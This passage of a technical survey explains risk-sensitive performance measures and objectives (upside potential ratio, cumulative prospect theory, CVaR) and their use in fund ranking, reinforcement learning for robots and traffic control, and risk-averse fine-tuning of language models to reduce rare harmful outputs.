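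The choice of target didn't matter much either. Raising it from 0 to 1% a month kept the correlation between the old and new rankings slightly above 90%. Still, a manager could care about the remaining differences. When the upside potential ratio replaced the Sharpe ratio, about 13% of funds rose more than 98 places or fell more than 79. With three outliers removed, the skewness (lopsidedness) of a fund's returns explained 39% of the differences in ranking.

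These figures may not hold for other funds or periods. Caporin and Lisi (2011) found that correlations between rankings by different performance measures changed over time and with the length of the record. The Euronext study also covered only funds with a full six-year record, so it excluded any fund that collapsed and closed during those years. A strategy with a 1% monthly chance of a crash has a nearly even chance of going 72 months without one, and no test for a normal distribution could then detect the risk.

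Even where the rankings agree, the ratios may suit different investors. In *Risk-Adjusted Performance Measures and Implied Risk Attitudes*, Plantinga and de Groot compared fund rankings under several measures with rankings by investors' preferences. The Sharpe ratio and the average return matched the preferences of investors with low risk aversion, while the Sortino and upside potential ratios matched those of investors with intermediate or high risk aversion. Plantinga and colleagues also describe related work in which the two researchers tried to match the Sharpe ranking of 105 funds to one based on a quadratic utility function, the usual textbook justification for measuring risk by variance. The correlation between the two rankings never exceeded 79%, whatever degree of risk aversion they assumed.

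### Choosing a portfolio

Ranking existing funds is easier than deciding how much of each asset to hold. *Portfolio optimization in an upside potential and downside risk framework* (Cumova and Nawrocki, 2014) states that earlier work on upper and lower partial moments, including the 1999 paper, provided only dominance rules. Such a rule can rank one portfolio above another if, for instance, it has more upside and no more downside, but it doesn't provide a way to build the better portfolio.

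Their model computes portfolios on an efficient frontier, where an investor can get more upside only by accepting more downside. The investor chooses the powers used in the two partial moments. For gains, a power below 1 reflects caution, and a power above 1 reflects a preference for rare large gains. For losses, a power above 1 penalizes large shortfalls more heavily, as in downside deviation, while a power below 1 reflects a willingness to gamble to avoid a certain loss.

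Measures that use only lower partial moments treat every dollar of return above the target as equally valuable, which Cumova and Nawrocki consider the main disadvantage of these measures. The upside potential ratio does the same, because it raises gains to the power of 1. Their model allows other powers, so it can represent several theories of utility. It can reproduce prospect theory's curves for gains and losses, but the powers can't replace the theory's decision weights.

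An investor who mainly fears ruin can choose a high power for losses, which is another way to lower the utility of a disaster. Raising the power from 2 to 4 makes a 20% loss count 160,000 times as much as a 1% loss, instead of 400 times.

### Gaming a record that contains no crash

Fund A has a 48.5% chance of going 72 months without losing money. If it does, its recorded downside deviation is zero and its recorded upside potential ratio is infinite. If it loses money once, the recorded ratio is 0.42. The fund's true ratio is 0.50, so six years of data will make it look either perfect or somewhat worse than it is.

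A fund manager can exploit this deliberately. Suppose the manager of Fund B sells insurance against a market crash that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each month. The buyers pay 0.1% of the fund's value every month, and a crash would cost the fund everything. The price is fair, so the average return doesn't change, and selling the insurance takes no skill. In months without a crash, the fund now gains 1.1% or loses 0.9%, which raises its upside potential ratio from 1.79 to 2.19. The true ratio, including the crash, is only 0.28. But there is a 93% chance of no crash in six years, in which case investors will see an improvement in the fund's record.

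Goetzmann and colleagues worked out which strategies produce the highest Sharpe ratio without any skill. The best fixed strategy sells both put and call options, which are rights to sell and to buy at a fixed price, respectively. It gives up its highest gains and accepts very large losses in a crash in return for regular, modest income. Such a fund has a high Sharpe ratio even when the calculation includes the crash, and the ratio is even higher over a short record without one.

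They suggest that something like this happened at Integral Investment Management, a hedge fund in Dallas that boasted of the industry's highest Sharpe ratio in 1998. Its manager reportedly said the fund could guarantee profits of 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets, and could lose money only if certain stocks fell by more than 30%. The fund had apparently sold put options on US stock indexes. The Art Institute of Chicago, one of its investors, lost nearly $43 million.

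Other ratios are open to similar tricks. *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (Ingersoll and Welch, 2007) reports that managers can substantially inflate popular measures even when trading costs are high. It also derives a measure that managers can't manipulate under certain conditions. This measure again resembles an average utility, with a power utility function averaged over the fund's returns. *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* finds that it penalizes a fund for rare large losses.

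With high enough risk aversion, power utility is minus infinity when an investor loses everything, so an investor maximizing its expected value would reject the fivefold holding of Fund A, even though that holding left the upside potential ratio unchanged. But an average over past returns can't include a crash that hasn't happened yet. To find the danger in Fund B, an investor would need to know what its manager had sold.

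### Training a policy on a ratio

So far, the investor has made a single choice. A trading program that adjusts its holdings every month makes a series of choices, and dynamic programming does not work well with ratios. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a program loses 10 immediately or gets to choose between two bets. The first bet is Fund B, which has an upside potential ratio of 1.79. The second gains 3 with probability 0.8 and otherwise loses 4, for a ratio of 1.34. The first bet is better on its own. But when the calculation includes the coin flip, the ratio is 0.06 for a plan to take the first bet and 0.17 for a plan to take the second. The possible loss of 10 accounts for most of the downside of both plans, so the second bet's extra risk barely lowers the ratio, while its larger gain raises it.

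The possible loss of 10 determines which bet belongs in the best plan, even though that loss can no longer happen when the program chooses a bet. A planner that works backward would choose the first bet and miss the better plan.

*Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Ma, Liu and Xia, 2025) gets around this for the Sharpe ratio. To maximize one quantity divided by another, a planner can guess the best achievable ratio, κ (kappa), and look for the policy that maximizes the numerator minus κ times the denominator. That policy's ratio becomes the next guess, and the guesses rise until they reach the best ratio. The paper applies this method, in effect, to the square of the Sharpe ratio. Because the variance depends on the policy's own average, a second loop tries different values for that average, and each resulting problem is an ordinary Markov decision process.

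The method provably finds a globally optimal policy. For random problems with 100 states and 100 actions, a faster version had to solve about 3,100 ordinary planning problems on average, far fewer than the theoretical limit of about 10⁴⁰⁰. However, the ratio uses the variance of the reward at each step, not the variance of the total, so it doesn't directly control the chance of a disastrous total.

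*Policy Gradient for Ratio Optimization* (Suttle, Koppel and Liu, 2022) trains a policy by trial and error to maximize the Omega ratio. This ratio is the average gain above the target divided by the average shortfall below it, so the algorithm estimates the two averages separately, then combines the estimates to decide how to adjust the policy. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the algorithm comes close to the best achievable ratio.

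In a small test, the program divided money among three simulated assets with average monthly returns of 2.5%, 5% and −2%, and it clearly outperformed a policy that divided the money at random. This shows that the algorithm learns, but not that it avoids rare disasters. The proof also requires the average shortfall to always be above zero. Each adjustment divides by the square of the estimated shortfall, so the adjustments can become very large if the program rarely incurs a loss.

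Others use ratios as rewards without solving the full ratio problem. Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Bitcoin Transaction Strategy Construction Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a bitcoin-trading program with the Omega ratio. The program earned 31.67% more than the best benchmark strategy in a simulation with real prices, but a higher return doesn't show that it took less risk. *Time your hedge with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) suggests the Sortino ratio as one possible reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (2025) breaks a similar ratio, with a target of 0, into approximate rewards for each step. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains on the exact Sharpe ratio instead, but reports that overfitting, in which a program fits chance patterns in its training data, still limits the benefit.

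No one appears to have published a sequential policy trained on the upside potential ratio itself. Ma and colleagues' survey of ratios in sequential problems includes the Sharpe and Omega ratios but not this one. A planner might be able to train such a policy using the utility function with the squared penalty. For a fixed k, dynamic programming can maximize the expected utility if the state includes the running total. The planner would then have to search over k, as the airline planner searched over θ.

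## Agents that copy human probability weighting

The upside potential ratio leaves probabilities unchanged. Other researchers have trained programs using the decision weights of cumulative prospect theory (CPT), so that a program treats a 1% risk of loss as if it were about 4%, as the people in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments did. Some want programs that choose as their users would, and others hope that the extra weight on rare losses will prevent disasters, but a program can match its users' choices without preventing disasters.

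### Scoring a policy by the rank of each result

Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, searched for the policy whose total reward has the highest CPT score. An average needs only a running sum, but a CPT weight depends on how a result ranks among all the results the policy can produce, so the program has to estimate the whole distribution. It runs the policy n times and sorts the totals. The i-th worst loss then gets the weight

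w(i/n) − w((i − 1)/n),

where w is the 1992 weighting formula for losses. In 100 runs, the weights fall from 0.040 for the worst loss to about 0.006 for a loss in the middle of the list. An ordinary average would give each of them 0.01.

This estimate takes many runs because the weighting curve is very steep near zero. Halving the error of an average takes four times as many runs, but halving the guaranteed error of a CPT score with the 1992 curve for gains takes nearly ten times as many. Jie, Prashanth and colleagues prove in *Stochastic optimization in a cumulative prospect theory framework* that no estimation method can improve on this rate for every equally steep curve.

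The program also can't overweight a disaster that never appears in its runs. Suppose the mail robot has a 0.001 chance of a fall and the program simulates 100 trips at a time. About 90% of these batches contain no fall, so the fall gets no weight. In most of the others, its weight is 0.040. The average weight over many batches is about 0.004, less than half the correct 0.0084. Prashanth and colleagues reduce this bias by increasing the number of runs as training continues.

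To improve the policy, the program changes all the policy's adjustable numbers slightly in a random direction and estimates the score, then does the same in the opposite direction. It moves the numbers in whichever direction scored better and repeats. This leads to a policy that no small change would improve, although a very different policy may be better. Jie and colleagues add a slower search that converges to the best setting of the numbers, if one exists.

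### Why the best policy may flip a coin

Dynamic programming calculates the value of a state from the states that follow it. This is impossible in general with CPT, because the weight of a fall depends on everything else that could have happened on the trip, including events the robot has already avoided. This is why the weights in the two-stage game in the section on insurance led to one choice at the start and the opposite choice halfway through.

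Some researchers restore dynamic programming by applying CPT again at every step. In *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2021) do this for agents that must reach a target while avoiding obstacles, with the aim of mimicking a human operator, and prove that their calculation converges. But weighting the risk at every step can give a very different result from weighting the total risk. Suppose each of 100 steps has a 0.1% chance of disaster and nothing else is at stake. The total chance is about 9.5%, which the 1992 curve turns into 17%. A planner that applied the curve at every step would turn each 0.1% into 0.84% and act as if the total were 57%, making it far more cautious than a person who had been told the total risk.

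Under CPT, an agent that flips a coin to choose between two policies can score higher than it would with either one. Under expected utility it can't, because it gets the average of their scores. Suppose one action has a 50% chance of winning 100 and another has a 10% chance of winning 250. With the 1992 estimates, they score 24.2 and 24.0. Flipping a coin between them gives a 25% chance of 100 and a 5% chance of 250, which scores 27.7. Halving the chance of the larger prize lowers its weight by only 29%, so spreading the probability over two prizes raises the score. Once the coin has landed, though, the agent still has to choose between the same two actions, and flipping again would again score higher, so the policy is best only for an agent that commits to it in advance.

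*Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (Lepel and Barakat, 2024) shows that the need for randomness comes from the probability weights, not the value function. It also shows that the best policy may have to depend on past rewards, even with an exponential utility function, where a policy that maximizes expected utility could ignore them.

### Traffic lights and long delays

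Prashanth and colleagues tested their method on simulated traffic lights. They assumed that drivers compare their delay with the delay they would have had under fixed-timer lights, so a shorter delay is a gain and a longer one is a loss. They trained one policy to minimize the average delay, one on the CPT value function without the weights, and one on the full CPT score. Each policy then controlled the lights in 100 test simulations.

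The fixed-timer lights had a CPT score of −46.14. In slides from a talk on the work, Prashanth (2016) shows scores of roughly 15 to 50 for nearly all runs of the CPT policy, −190 to −75 for the policy without weights, and −340 to −155 for the average-delay policy. A reviewer for ICML, the conference that published the paper, called this unsurprising because the other two policies had different objectives. Both also did worse than the fixed timer, which is more surprising and may mean that they needed more training. In Jie and colleagues' later version, with longer training, the average-delay policy scored 53.31 and the CPT policy 59.91.

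The later version also reports the delays. The CPT policy averaged a delay of 116.21 time units, compared with 111.67 for the average-delay policy, but it avoided very long waits. Jie and colleagues plot the delays for one of the twelve routes, on a scale that runs to about 525 for the average-delay policy but only to about 155 for the CPT policy. Drivers on that route therefore gave up a little time on average but avoided the worst delays, a trade many of them would probably accept.

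This experiment had no policy that used the value function alone, so it can't show whether the weights caused the difference. A rough calculation suggests that they could have. A 1% chance of a delay 400 units longer than under the fixed timer adds 4 units to the average delay. With the value function alone, this counts as a harm of 4.4, and the decision weight raises it to 17.4.

Another ICML reviewer asked whose preferences the program should use, and why it should apply CPT to the total reward when people may react to rewards as they arrive. The traffic experiment used median estimates from Tversky and Kahneman's 25 students. In a separate test, Jie and colleagues weighted losses 0.25 times as much as gains, instead of the usual 2.25 times. An option with an average of 0.5 and a very wide spread then scored higher than one with an average of 2.5 and a third of the spread. With the usual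 factor of 2.25, the wide option would score below zero. Agents described as "human-like" can therefore have different attitudes to risk, and a designer who gets one number wrong can make a cautious agent seek risk.

### A robot in a crowd

In *Deep CPT-RL*, Markowitz, Chau and Wang (2021) applied CPT to a robot controlled by a large neural network. They wanted agents to take account of rare but consequential events, as people do. The robot had to cross a space full of simulated pedestrians who couldn't see it. It earned 0.1 for each unit of distance toward its goal, up to 1 in total, and lost 0.02 for each unit of time. A run ended when the robot reached the goal, hit a pedestrian or ran out of time.

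The random-direction search works poorly with so many adjustable numbers, so Markowitz and colleagues first trained the whole network to maximize average reward by a standard method. They then reset the last layer and retrained only that layer, separately for each of three objectives: average reward, CPT score, and conditional value at risk, here the average of the worst 25% of results. They tested each robot 5,000 times with 10 pedestrians, as in training, and again with 11 to 15.

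| | Average reward | CPT | Worst 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal, 10 pedestrians | 29.4% | 34.3% | 2.8% |
| Mean reward, 10 pedestrians | 0.418 | 0.432 | 0.262 |
| 1st percentile of reward, 10 pedestrians | −0.172 | −0.085 | −0.029 |
| Reached the goal, 11–15 pedestrians | 18.8% | 24.0% | 1.8% |
| 1st percentile of reward, 11–15 pedestrians | −0.066 | −0.123 | −0.020 |

The CPT robot moved more slowly and reached the goal more often. With 10 pedestrians, its worst results were better than those of the average-reward robot, but they were worse in the larger crowds.

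These figures are weak evidence that CPT prevents disasters. The CPT robot also earned a higher average reward than the robot trained to maximize average reward, by more than sampling error would explain. The average-reward robot therefore had not found the best policy for its objective, and at least part of the CPT robot's advantage may come from a more successful search. Markowitz and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the way CPT treats losses near the reference point, and say that the probability weights "may have played a small role".

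The reward also has no penalty for hitting a pedestrian, apart from the progress the robot can no longer make. A robot that hits someone immediately scores about 0. Scores below that come from runs in which the robot used up time without getting much closer to its goal. The robot trained on its worst results avoided those scores and almost never arrived. A designer who cares about pedestrians would need a much larger penalty for collisions, because changing how the robot weights probabilities can't make up for a harm that the reward leaves out.

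### Faster learning and exact planning

Lepel and Barakat found a more direct way to improve a policy. In a standard policy-gradient method, the program makes the actions in a run more likely in proportion to the run's total reward R. Their theorem replaces R with

φ(R) = ∫₀^(u⁺(R)) w₊′(P(u⁺ > z)) dz − ∫₀^(u⁻(R)) w₋′(P(u⁻ > z)) dz.

The terms u⁺ and u⁻ are how large a gain and a loss feel, and w′ is the slope of the weighting curve. Each slice of a loss counts in proportion to the slope at the probability of losing more. With the 1992 curve for losses, the slope is about 2.6 at a probability of 1% and 0.63 at 50%, so the program learns much more from the extreme part of a large loss than from an ordinary loss. If w is a straight line and utility is linear, φ(R) equals R.

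The number of runs this method needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so it suits large networks better. But the theorem requires the curve's slope to stay below a fixed bound, and the slope of the 1992 curve grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A designer therefore has to flatten the curve for the rarest events before the theorem applies. Lepel and Barakat assume that experts or surveys have already supplied the weights, and they aim to align the agent with those preferences. Their theorem does not guarantee anything about how often the agent meets a disaster.

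In *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) study planning with known probabilities. They mainly consider processes that pay a reward only on reaching a final state. The CPT score depends only on the probability of ending in each one, so the planner can work out which combinations of probabilities are achievable and search among them for the highest score. The best policy may have to randomize, but it doesn't need memory, because there are no earlier rewards to remember.

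Their algorithm runs until its score is as close to the best possible score as the user asks, whereas the learning methods don't show how close they are. The algorithm's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, but it grows only polynomially when the task is to score a given process with no choices to make.

Brihaye and colleagues compare two bets. The safe one has a 95% chance of paying €20. The risky one gains €50 with 51% probability, loses €5 with 44% probability, and otherwise changes nothing. The risky bet has the higher average, €23.30 against €19, but the safe bet has the higher score under cumulative prospect theory (CPT), 11.07 against 10.19. According to Brihaye and colleagues, most people also choose the safe bet. Expected utility theory can explain this choice, although they say it can't, since a person with logarithmic utility who owned only €20 would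 also take the safe bet. The example shows a more human choice but doesn't show CPT preventing a disaster, because the worst outcome is a loss of €5.

### Misperception as a cause of disasters

Lee and colleagues see human weighting as a source of disasters. A black swan is a rare event with very high costs, and people usually blame such events on a changing world. Lee and colleagues argue that one can also occur in a world that never changes, if people misjudge how likely it is and how bad it would be. They describe this with three Markov decision processes:

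- The ground process is the world as it is.
- The human process has the same states and actions, but a value curve distorts the rewards and a weighting curve distorts how often each state and action seem to occur.
- The human-estimation process is what a person infers from experience of the distorted world.

A black swan in their sense is an action in a state that has a small but real probability, which the person perceives as zero, and a loss much larger than it seems. Their main theorem concerns what a person can learn. With more experience, the estimates approach the human process, but the human process stays a certain distance from the ground process. Under certain conditions, the gap between the perceived and true value of a policy is at least proportional to

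[(R_max − R_bs) × ε_min − R_bs × ε_bs] × (R_max − R_bs) × C / R_max².

R_max is the largest possible loss, and R_bs is the size above which the person underestimates a loss by more than C. The probability of each black swan lies between ε_min and ε_bs. More experience would have helped the students who sampled two unmarked buttons, but it can't help someone who applies the same distorting curve to every disaster.

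The bound is informative only when the first bracket is positive. Suppose the largest loss is 1,000, serious misperception starts at 100, and no black swan has a probability above 1%. If the rarest black swan has a probability of 0.5%, the bracket is 4.5 − 1 = 3.5. If its probability is 0.1%, the bracket is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the bound gives no information. Because ε_min can't exceed ε_bs, the bracket can be positive only if serious misperception starts at less than half the largest loss. A person who misjudges the value of a policy may still choose the right one, for instance if they misjudge every policy by the same amount.

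Lee and colleagues also prove that distortion doesn't change the best policy when there is only one step. The theorem assumes that each action in a state has a fixed reward, so there are no probabilities to distort, and a value curve that never decreases can't make a worse reward look better. The theorem doesn't cover their own insurance example, which they model as two steps and three states. In that example, an agent that maximizes the average outcome accepts a 1% chance of losing 1,000, while an agent that uses the 1992 weights pays 15 to avoid it. Lee and colleagues also conclude that a short horizon may reduce the influence of human irrationality, but this doesn't follow, because buying insurance is a single decision and distorted weights can still change it.

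They give a similar theorem for processes with two states, arguing that the weights don't change which state is more likely. That argument isn't enough if actions have their own costs. The insurance choice also fits into two states, "safe" and "ruined". Paying 15 keeps the person safe, while not paying leads to ruin with 1% probability. Using the average again leads to a different choice than using the 1992 weights.

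Their real-world example is the bank Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt within 72 hours in 2008. They say that only investors' perception of the bank changed in that time. But a bank that depends on short-term loans can fail because its lenders lose confidence. The lenders' perception is therefore part of the bank's environment, so the example doesn't show a disaster in an unchanging environment.

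### Whether to copy the weights or correct them

Prashanth and colleagues assume that people overweight rare events, while Lee and colleagues assume that people underweight rare losses. The experiments in the earlier sections found both kinds of people. A program that copied the first kind would be cautious about rare losses, and one that copied the second would be reckless.

As with the mail robot's owner, copying makes sense if the weights are preferences and does harm if they are errors. If drivers who had seen the figures would still accept a slightly longer average trip to avoid an occasional very long one, the traffic lights should use the copied weights. Otherwise, the weights only slow drivers down. The traffic experiments used assumed weights, and no drivers were asked, so the results don't show whether the weights are preferences or errors.

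Prashanth and colleagues also defend the weights as protection against errors in the model. In their example, one stock gains $10,000 with a probability of 0.001 and another gains $11 for certain. The certain gain has the higher average, but if the true probability is 0.002, the gamble does. An agent with the 1992 weights takes the gamble in both cases, so this error doesn't change its choice. However, it would still take the gamble if the probability were only 1 in 18,000, when the average gain is about 56 cents. Inflating small probabilities helps offset a model's underestimates but makes its overestimates worse. A designer who distrusts a model could instead widen its margin of error for the dangerous events alone.

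CPT makes an agent seek risk when losses are likely. With the 1992 estimates, a certain loss of 100 has a harm of 57.5 and an 80% chance of losing 150 has a harm of 55.0 (omitting the common factor of 2.25). The agent therefore gambles, although this raises its average loss from 100 to 120. If the designer lowers the reference point by 150, the same outcomes become a certain gain of 50 or a 20% chance of gaining 150, and the agent prefers the certain gain. An agent that has fallen behind an ambitious target would thus take risks that it would refuse under a modest one, which could be dangerous if, for example, the agent is a delivery robot running late near a staircase.

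Markowitz and colleagues suggest that imitating humans may be "a mere stepping stone" to better ways of handling risk. CPT allows separate curves for gains and losses, so a designer could keep the extra weight on rare losses but leave out people's taste for long shots and their tendency to gamble when losses are likely. The agent would then no longer copy a person. For the mail robot, a designer could get the same caution by multiplying the penalty for a fall by 8.4, the factor by which the 1992 formula inflates a risk of 0.001. Ordinary dynamic programming would then find the best route.

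## Training a language model against its worst outputs

The designer of a mail robot knows that falls are the danger and can raise the penalty for them directly. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it can go wrong in more ways than anyone could list. Developers therefore often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second program called the reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer, and the language model then trains to earn a high average score from the reward model. A penalty keeps it close to the model it started from, so the objective for a policy π is

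E[r(x, y)] − β × E[log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))].

Here r is the score for response y to prompt x, π₀ is the starting model, and β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. The globally optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose β is 1, and a harmful response has an original probability of 1 in 1,000 and scores 7 points lower than every other response. Training to the optimum makes it about 1,100 times rarer, or roughly 1 in 1.1 million. Its probability never reaches zero, because e^(r/β) is always positive.

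If a model has a 1 in 1 million chance of producing a harmful output per response, a million responses contain one harmful output on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63%. A billion responses a day would contain about 1,000. Yet if harmful outputs score 7 points less than the rest, they lower the average score across all responses by only 0.000007.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the training. When the models always chose the most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests and Olmo-3-7B to 0.3%. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of the requests and Olmo to 17.9%. An automated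 judge decided which responses were harmful. If it wrongly flagged 1 safe response in 10,000, it would produce at least one false alarm for 63% of requests. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that false alarms are rarer than that, at least for Olmo's responses.

### Averaging the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction of cases, α. Suppose a model's responses score 10 with probability 0.90, 0 with probability 0.08, and −100 with probability 0.02. The average score is 7. The worst 5% consists of the 2% that score −100 and another 3% that score 0, so

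CVaR = (0.02 × (−100) + 0.03 × 0) / 0.05 = −40.

For a score Z, the general formula is

CVaR_α(Z) = the maximum over η of (η − E[max(η − Z, 0)] / α).

The best threshold η (eta) is the value at risk, which is the percentile criterion from the airline section. Here η is 0, so the formula gives 0 − 0.02 × 100 / 0.05 = −40. With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0, it approaches the worst outcome.

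People often describe CVaR as the average of all scores at or below the threshold. That definition would give −20 here, because 8% of the responses tie at 0. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023) point out in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* that the two definitions agree when scores vary continuously.

They also call CVaR a coherent risk measure. Mathematicians use this term for a measure of losses that meets four conditions:

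- If one option never loses less than another, its risk is at least as high.
- Adding a fixed loss to every outcome adds the same amount to the risk.
- Doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- The risk of two activities together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.

Value at risk fails the last condition. Suppose two chatbots each have an independent 4% chance of causing a loss of 100. At the 95th percentile, each has a value at risk of 0. But the chance that at least one causes a loss is 7.84%, so together they have a value at risk of 100. A company could make this risk disappear from its reports by assessing each chatbot separately. The average loss in the worst 5% of cases is 80 for each chatbot and 103.2 for the two together, which is less than 160. (Entropic risk, the measure based on exponential utility, fails the third condition.)

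### Planning for the worst fraction step by step

With CVaR, the best action can depend on the reward already collected. For a fixed threshold η, the planner tries to minimize the average shortfall below η. Suppose η is 10 and the last choice is between a certain gain of 4 and a coin flip for 10 or nothing. An agent that already has 6 should take the certain gain, which leaves no shortfall. An agent with 0 should flip the coin, because its average shortfall is then 5 instead of 6. Wang and colleagues use an earlier solution, which adds the remaining "budget" (η minus the rewards so far) to the state. Dynamic programming then works for each η, and the planner searches for the best η. A language model partly avoids this difficulty, because its state is the whole text so far.

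An agent may also reject a plan it earlier judged best, which economists call time inconsistency. Suppose an agent judges plans by the average of their worst 20% of outcomes. A coin flip decides whether it loses nothing or must choose between a certain loss of 6 and a 20% chance of losing 10. Before the flip, a plan to gamble has a 10% chance of losing 10, so its worst 20% of outcomes average −5. A plan to take the certain loss scores −6, so the agent prefers to gamble. If the flip goes badly, the gamble scores −10, because the chance of losing 10 is now 20% and makes up all of the worst 20% of outcomes. The agent now prefers the certain loss, much as the player in the two-stage game switched to the certain prize.

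The agent can commit to the original plan, or it can apply the risk measure again at every step, which makes the plan consistent but more cautious. In the example, an agent using the second approach takes the certain loss and scores −6 instead of −5. The caution compounds, since the worst 20% of the worst 20% is the worst 4%. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) uses the second approach for language models because it allows standard dynamic programming.

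Training on the worst fraction also discards most of the data. If a program generates 128 responses and keeps the worst 1%, it learns from two of them. Early in training, the program can learn very little from the worst responses about how to do well. Wang and colleagues prove a lower limit on the losses incurred during learning. It implies that in the hardest problems, the number of trials needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1/α, where α is the fraction of worst cases considered. Learning to do well in the worst 1% of cases can therefore take about 100 times as many trials as learning to do well on average.

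### Fine-tuning on the lowest scores

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, adapted RLHF to concentrate on low-scoring responses. They gave language models the beginning of a text to complete in three tasks:

- continue a movie review so that it sounds positive, with up to 64 tokens of prompt and 48 of continuation
- continue a comment from a Wikipedia discussion page without toxic language, with up to 8 tokens of prompt and 32 of continuation
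- continue a passage of web text without toxic language, with up to 32 tokens of prompt and 32 of continuation

The main model was GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. The researchers also trained GPT-J, which has 6 billion, on the movie reviews. Existing classifiers for sentiment and toxicity provided the reward and also scored the final results, so the tests can't detect the classifiers' own errors.

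In each round, the program generated 128 responses. It trained on all of them for the first 30 rounds, so that it would also learn from good responses, and then gradually dropped the highest-scoring ones. Only in the last 5% of training did it reach the final fractions, which were the worst 40% for movie reviews and the worst 20% for Wikipedia comments. For movie reviews, this was about ten of the 194 rounds.

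The comparison models included plain GPT-2, GPT-2 with an added instruction to be positive or non-toxic, and GPT-2 after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good examples. Two others came from earlier work. DExperts steers word choice with two additional models, and Quark trains a model to unlearn bad behavior. The Quark models were larger versions of GPT-2. The table shows average scores on the worst prompts, and higher scores are better.

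| | Movie reviews | Wikipedia comments | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| GPT-2 with instruction | −2.60 | 0.64 | 1.66 |
| DExperts | −2.64 | 0.42 | 1.59 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Quark | −2.01 | 1.52 | 2.59 |
| Ordinary RLHF | −1.16 | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| Risk-averse RLHF | −0.44 | 2.06 | 2.83 |

Risk-averse RLHF did best on all three tasks. Its improvement over ordinary RLHF is least certain for movie reviews, where results varied a lot among the three training runs (standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51, compared with less than 0.08 for the other two tasks).

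Risk-averse RLHF also produced higher average scores over all prompts than ordinary RLHF. For GPT-J on movie reviews, the average was 1.24 against 1.01, and the score on the worst prompts was −1.11 against −1.51. For GPT-2 on web text, the average was 4.58 against 4.29. Each comparison comes from a single run. Oddly, training on low scores produced a higher average than training on all scores, though the same thing happened with the CPT robot in the crowd. One possible reason is that ordinary RLHF maximizes the score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the risk-averse model may have scored higher by drifting further. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, was slightly higher in every comparison, for example 47.4 against 44.3 for GPT-2 on movie reviews.

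The "worst" cases in these results are difficult prompts, such as the openings of very negative reviews, rather than rare bad responses to ordinary prompts. One prompt called a movie awful and its plot stupid, and ended with the words "The acting". The risk-averse model continued "was fantastic and I loved", which scored 0.69, while the continuation from ordinary RLHF scored −1.50. The experiment shows that the method handles difficult prompts better by the classifier's standard, but not that one-in-a-million outputs became rarer. The movie-review training generated about 25,000 responses, so such an output had only a 2.5% chance of appearing even once.

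### Adjustable caution

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that lets the user choose α for each response. α controls how the model mixes five small sets of additional parameters, which together increase its size by about 1%. A second network predicts the threshold η for each prompt. They optimize for the worst responses to each prompt separately, which is closer to the problem of rare outputs than Chaudhary and colleagues' ranking of responses to different prompts.

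They also trained models at fixed fractions with Chaudhary and colleagues' method. The table shows a small, 70-million-parameter model's scores on the worst 20% and the worst 80% of responses. Higher scores are better, and the two tasks use different scales.

| Training | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
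| Worst 50% | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

On the safety task, training on the worst 10% of responses gave better results even across the worst 80%, so caution did not reduce performance. There was a trade-off on movie reviews, although scores varied widely between runs. The adjustable model did about as well as separate models trained for each risk level. Stating the risk level in an untrained model's prompt had much less effect.

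Even the strictest of these settings gives weak protection against very rare outputs. Averaging over the worst 10% multiplies the weight of each output in that group by ten, so a 1 in 1 million output is treated as if its probability were 1 in 100,000. The 1992 probability-weighting formula inflates a 0.1% risk by about the same factor. A much smaller α would add more weight, but the program would then need millions of responses to find the worst ones.

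Other researchers constrain the harm instead. The earlier Safe RLHF method limits the average harmfulness of responses, so very safe responses can offset very harmful ones. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) replaces this limit with first-order stochastic dominance. For every level of harm, the new model must be no more likely than a reference model to exceed it. Many slightly safer responses then can't make up for a few terrible ones, but the new model's safety also depends on how safe the reference model is. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) controls the CVaR of a model's outputs without changing the model, with guarantees that hold for a limited amount of data.

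### Estimating what ordinary tests miss

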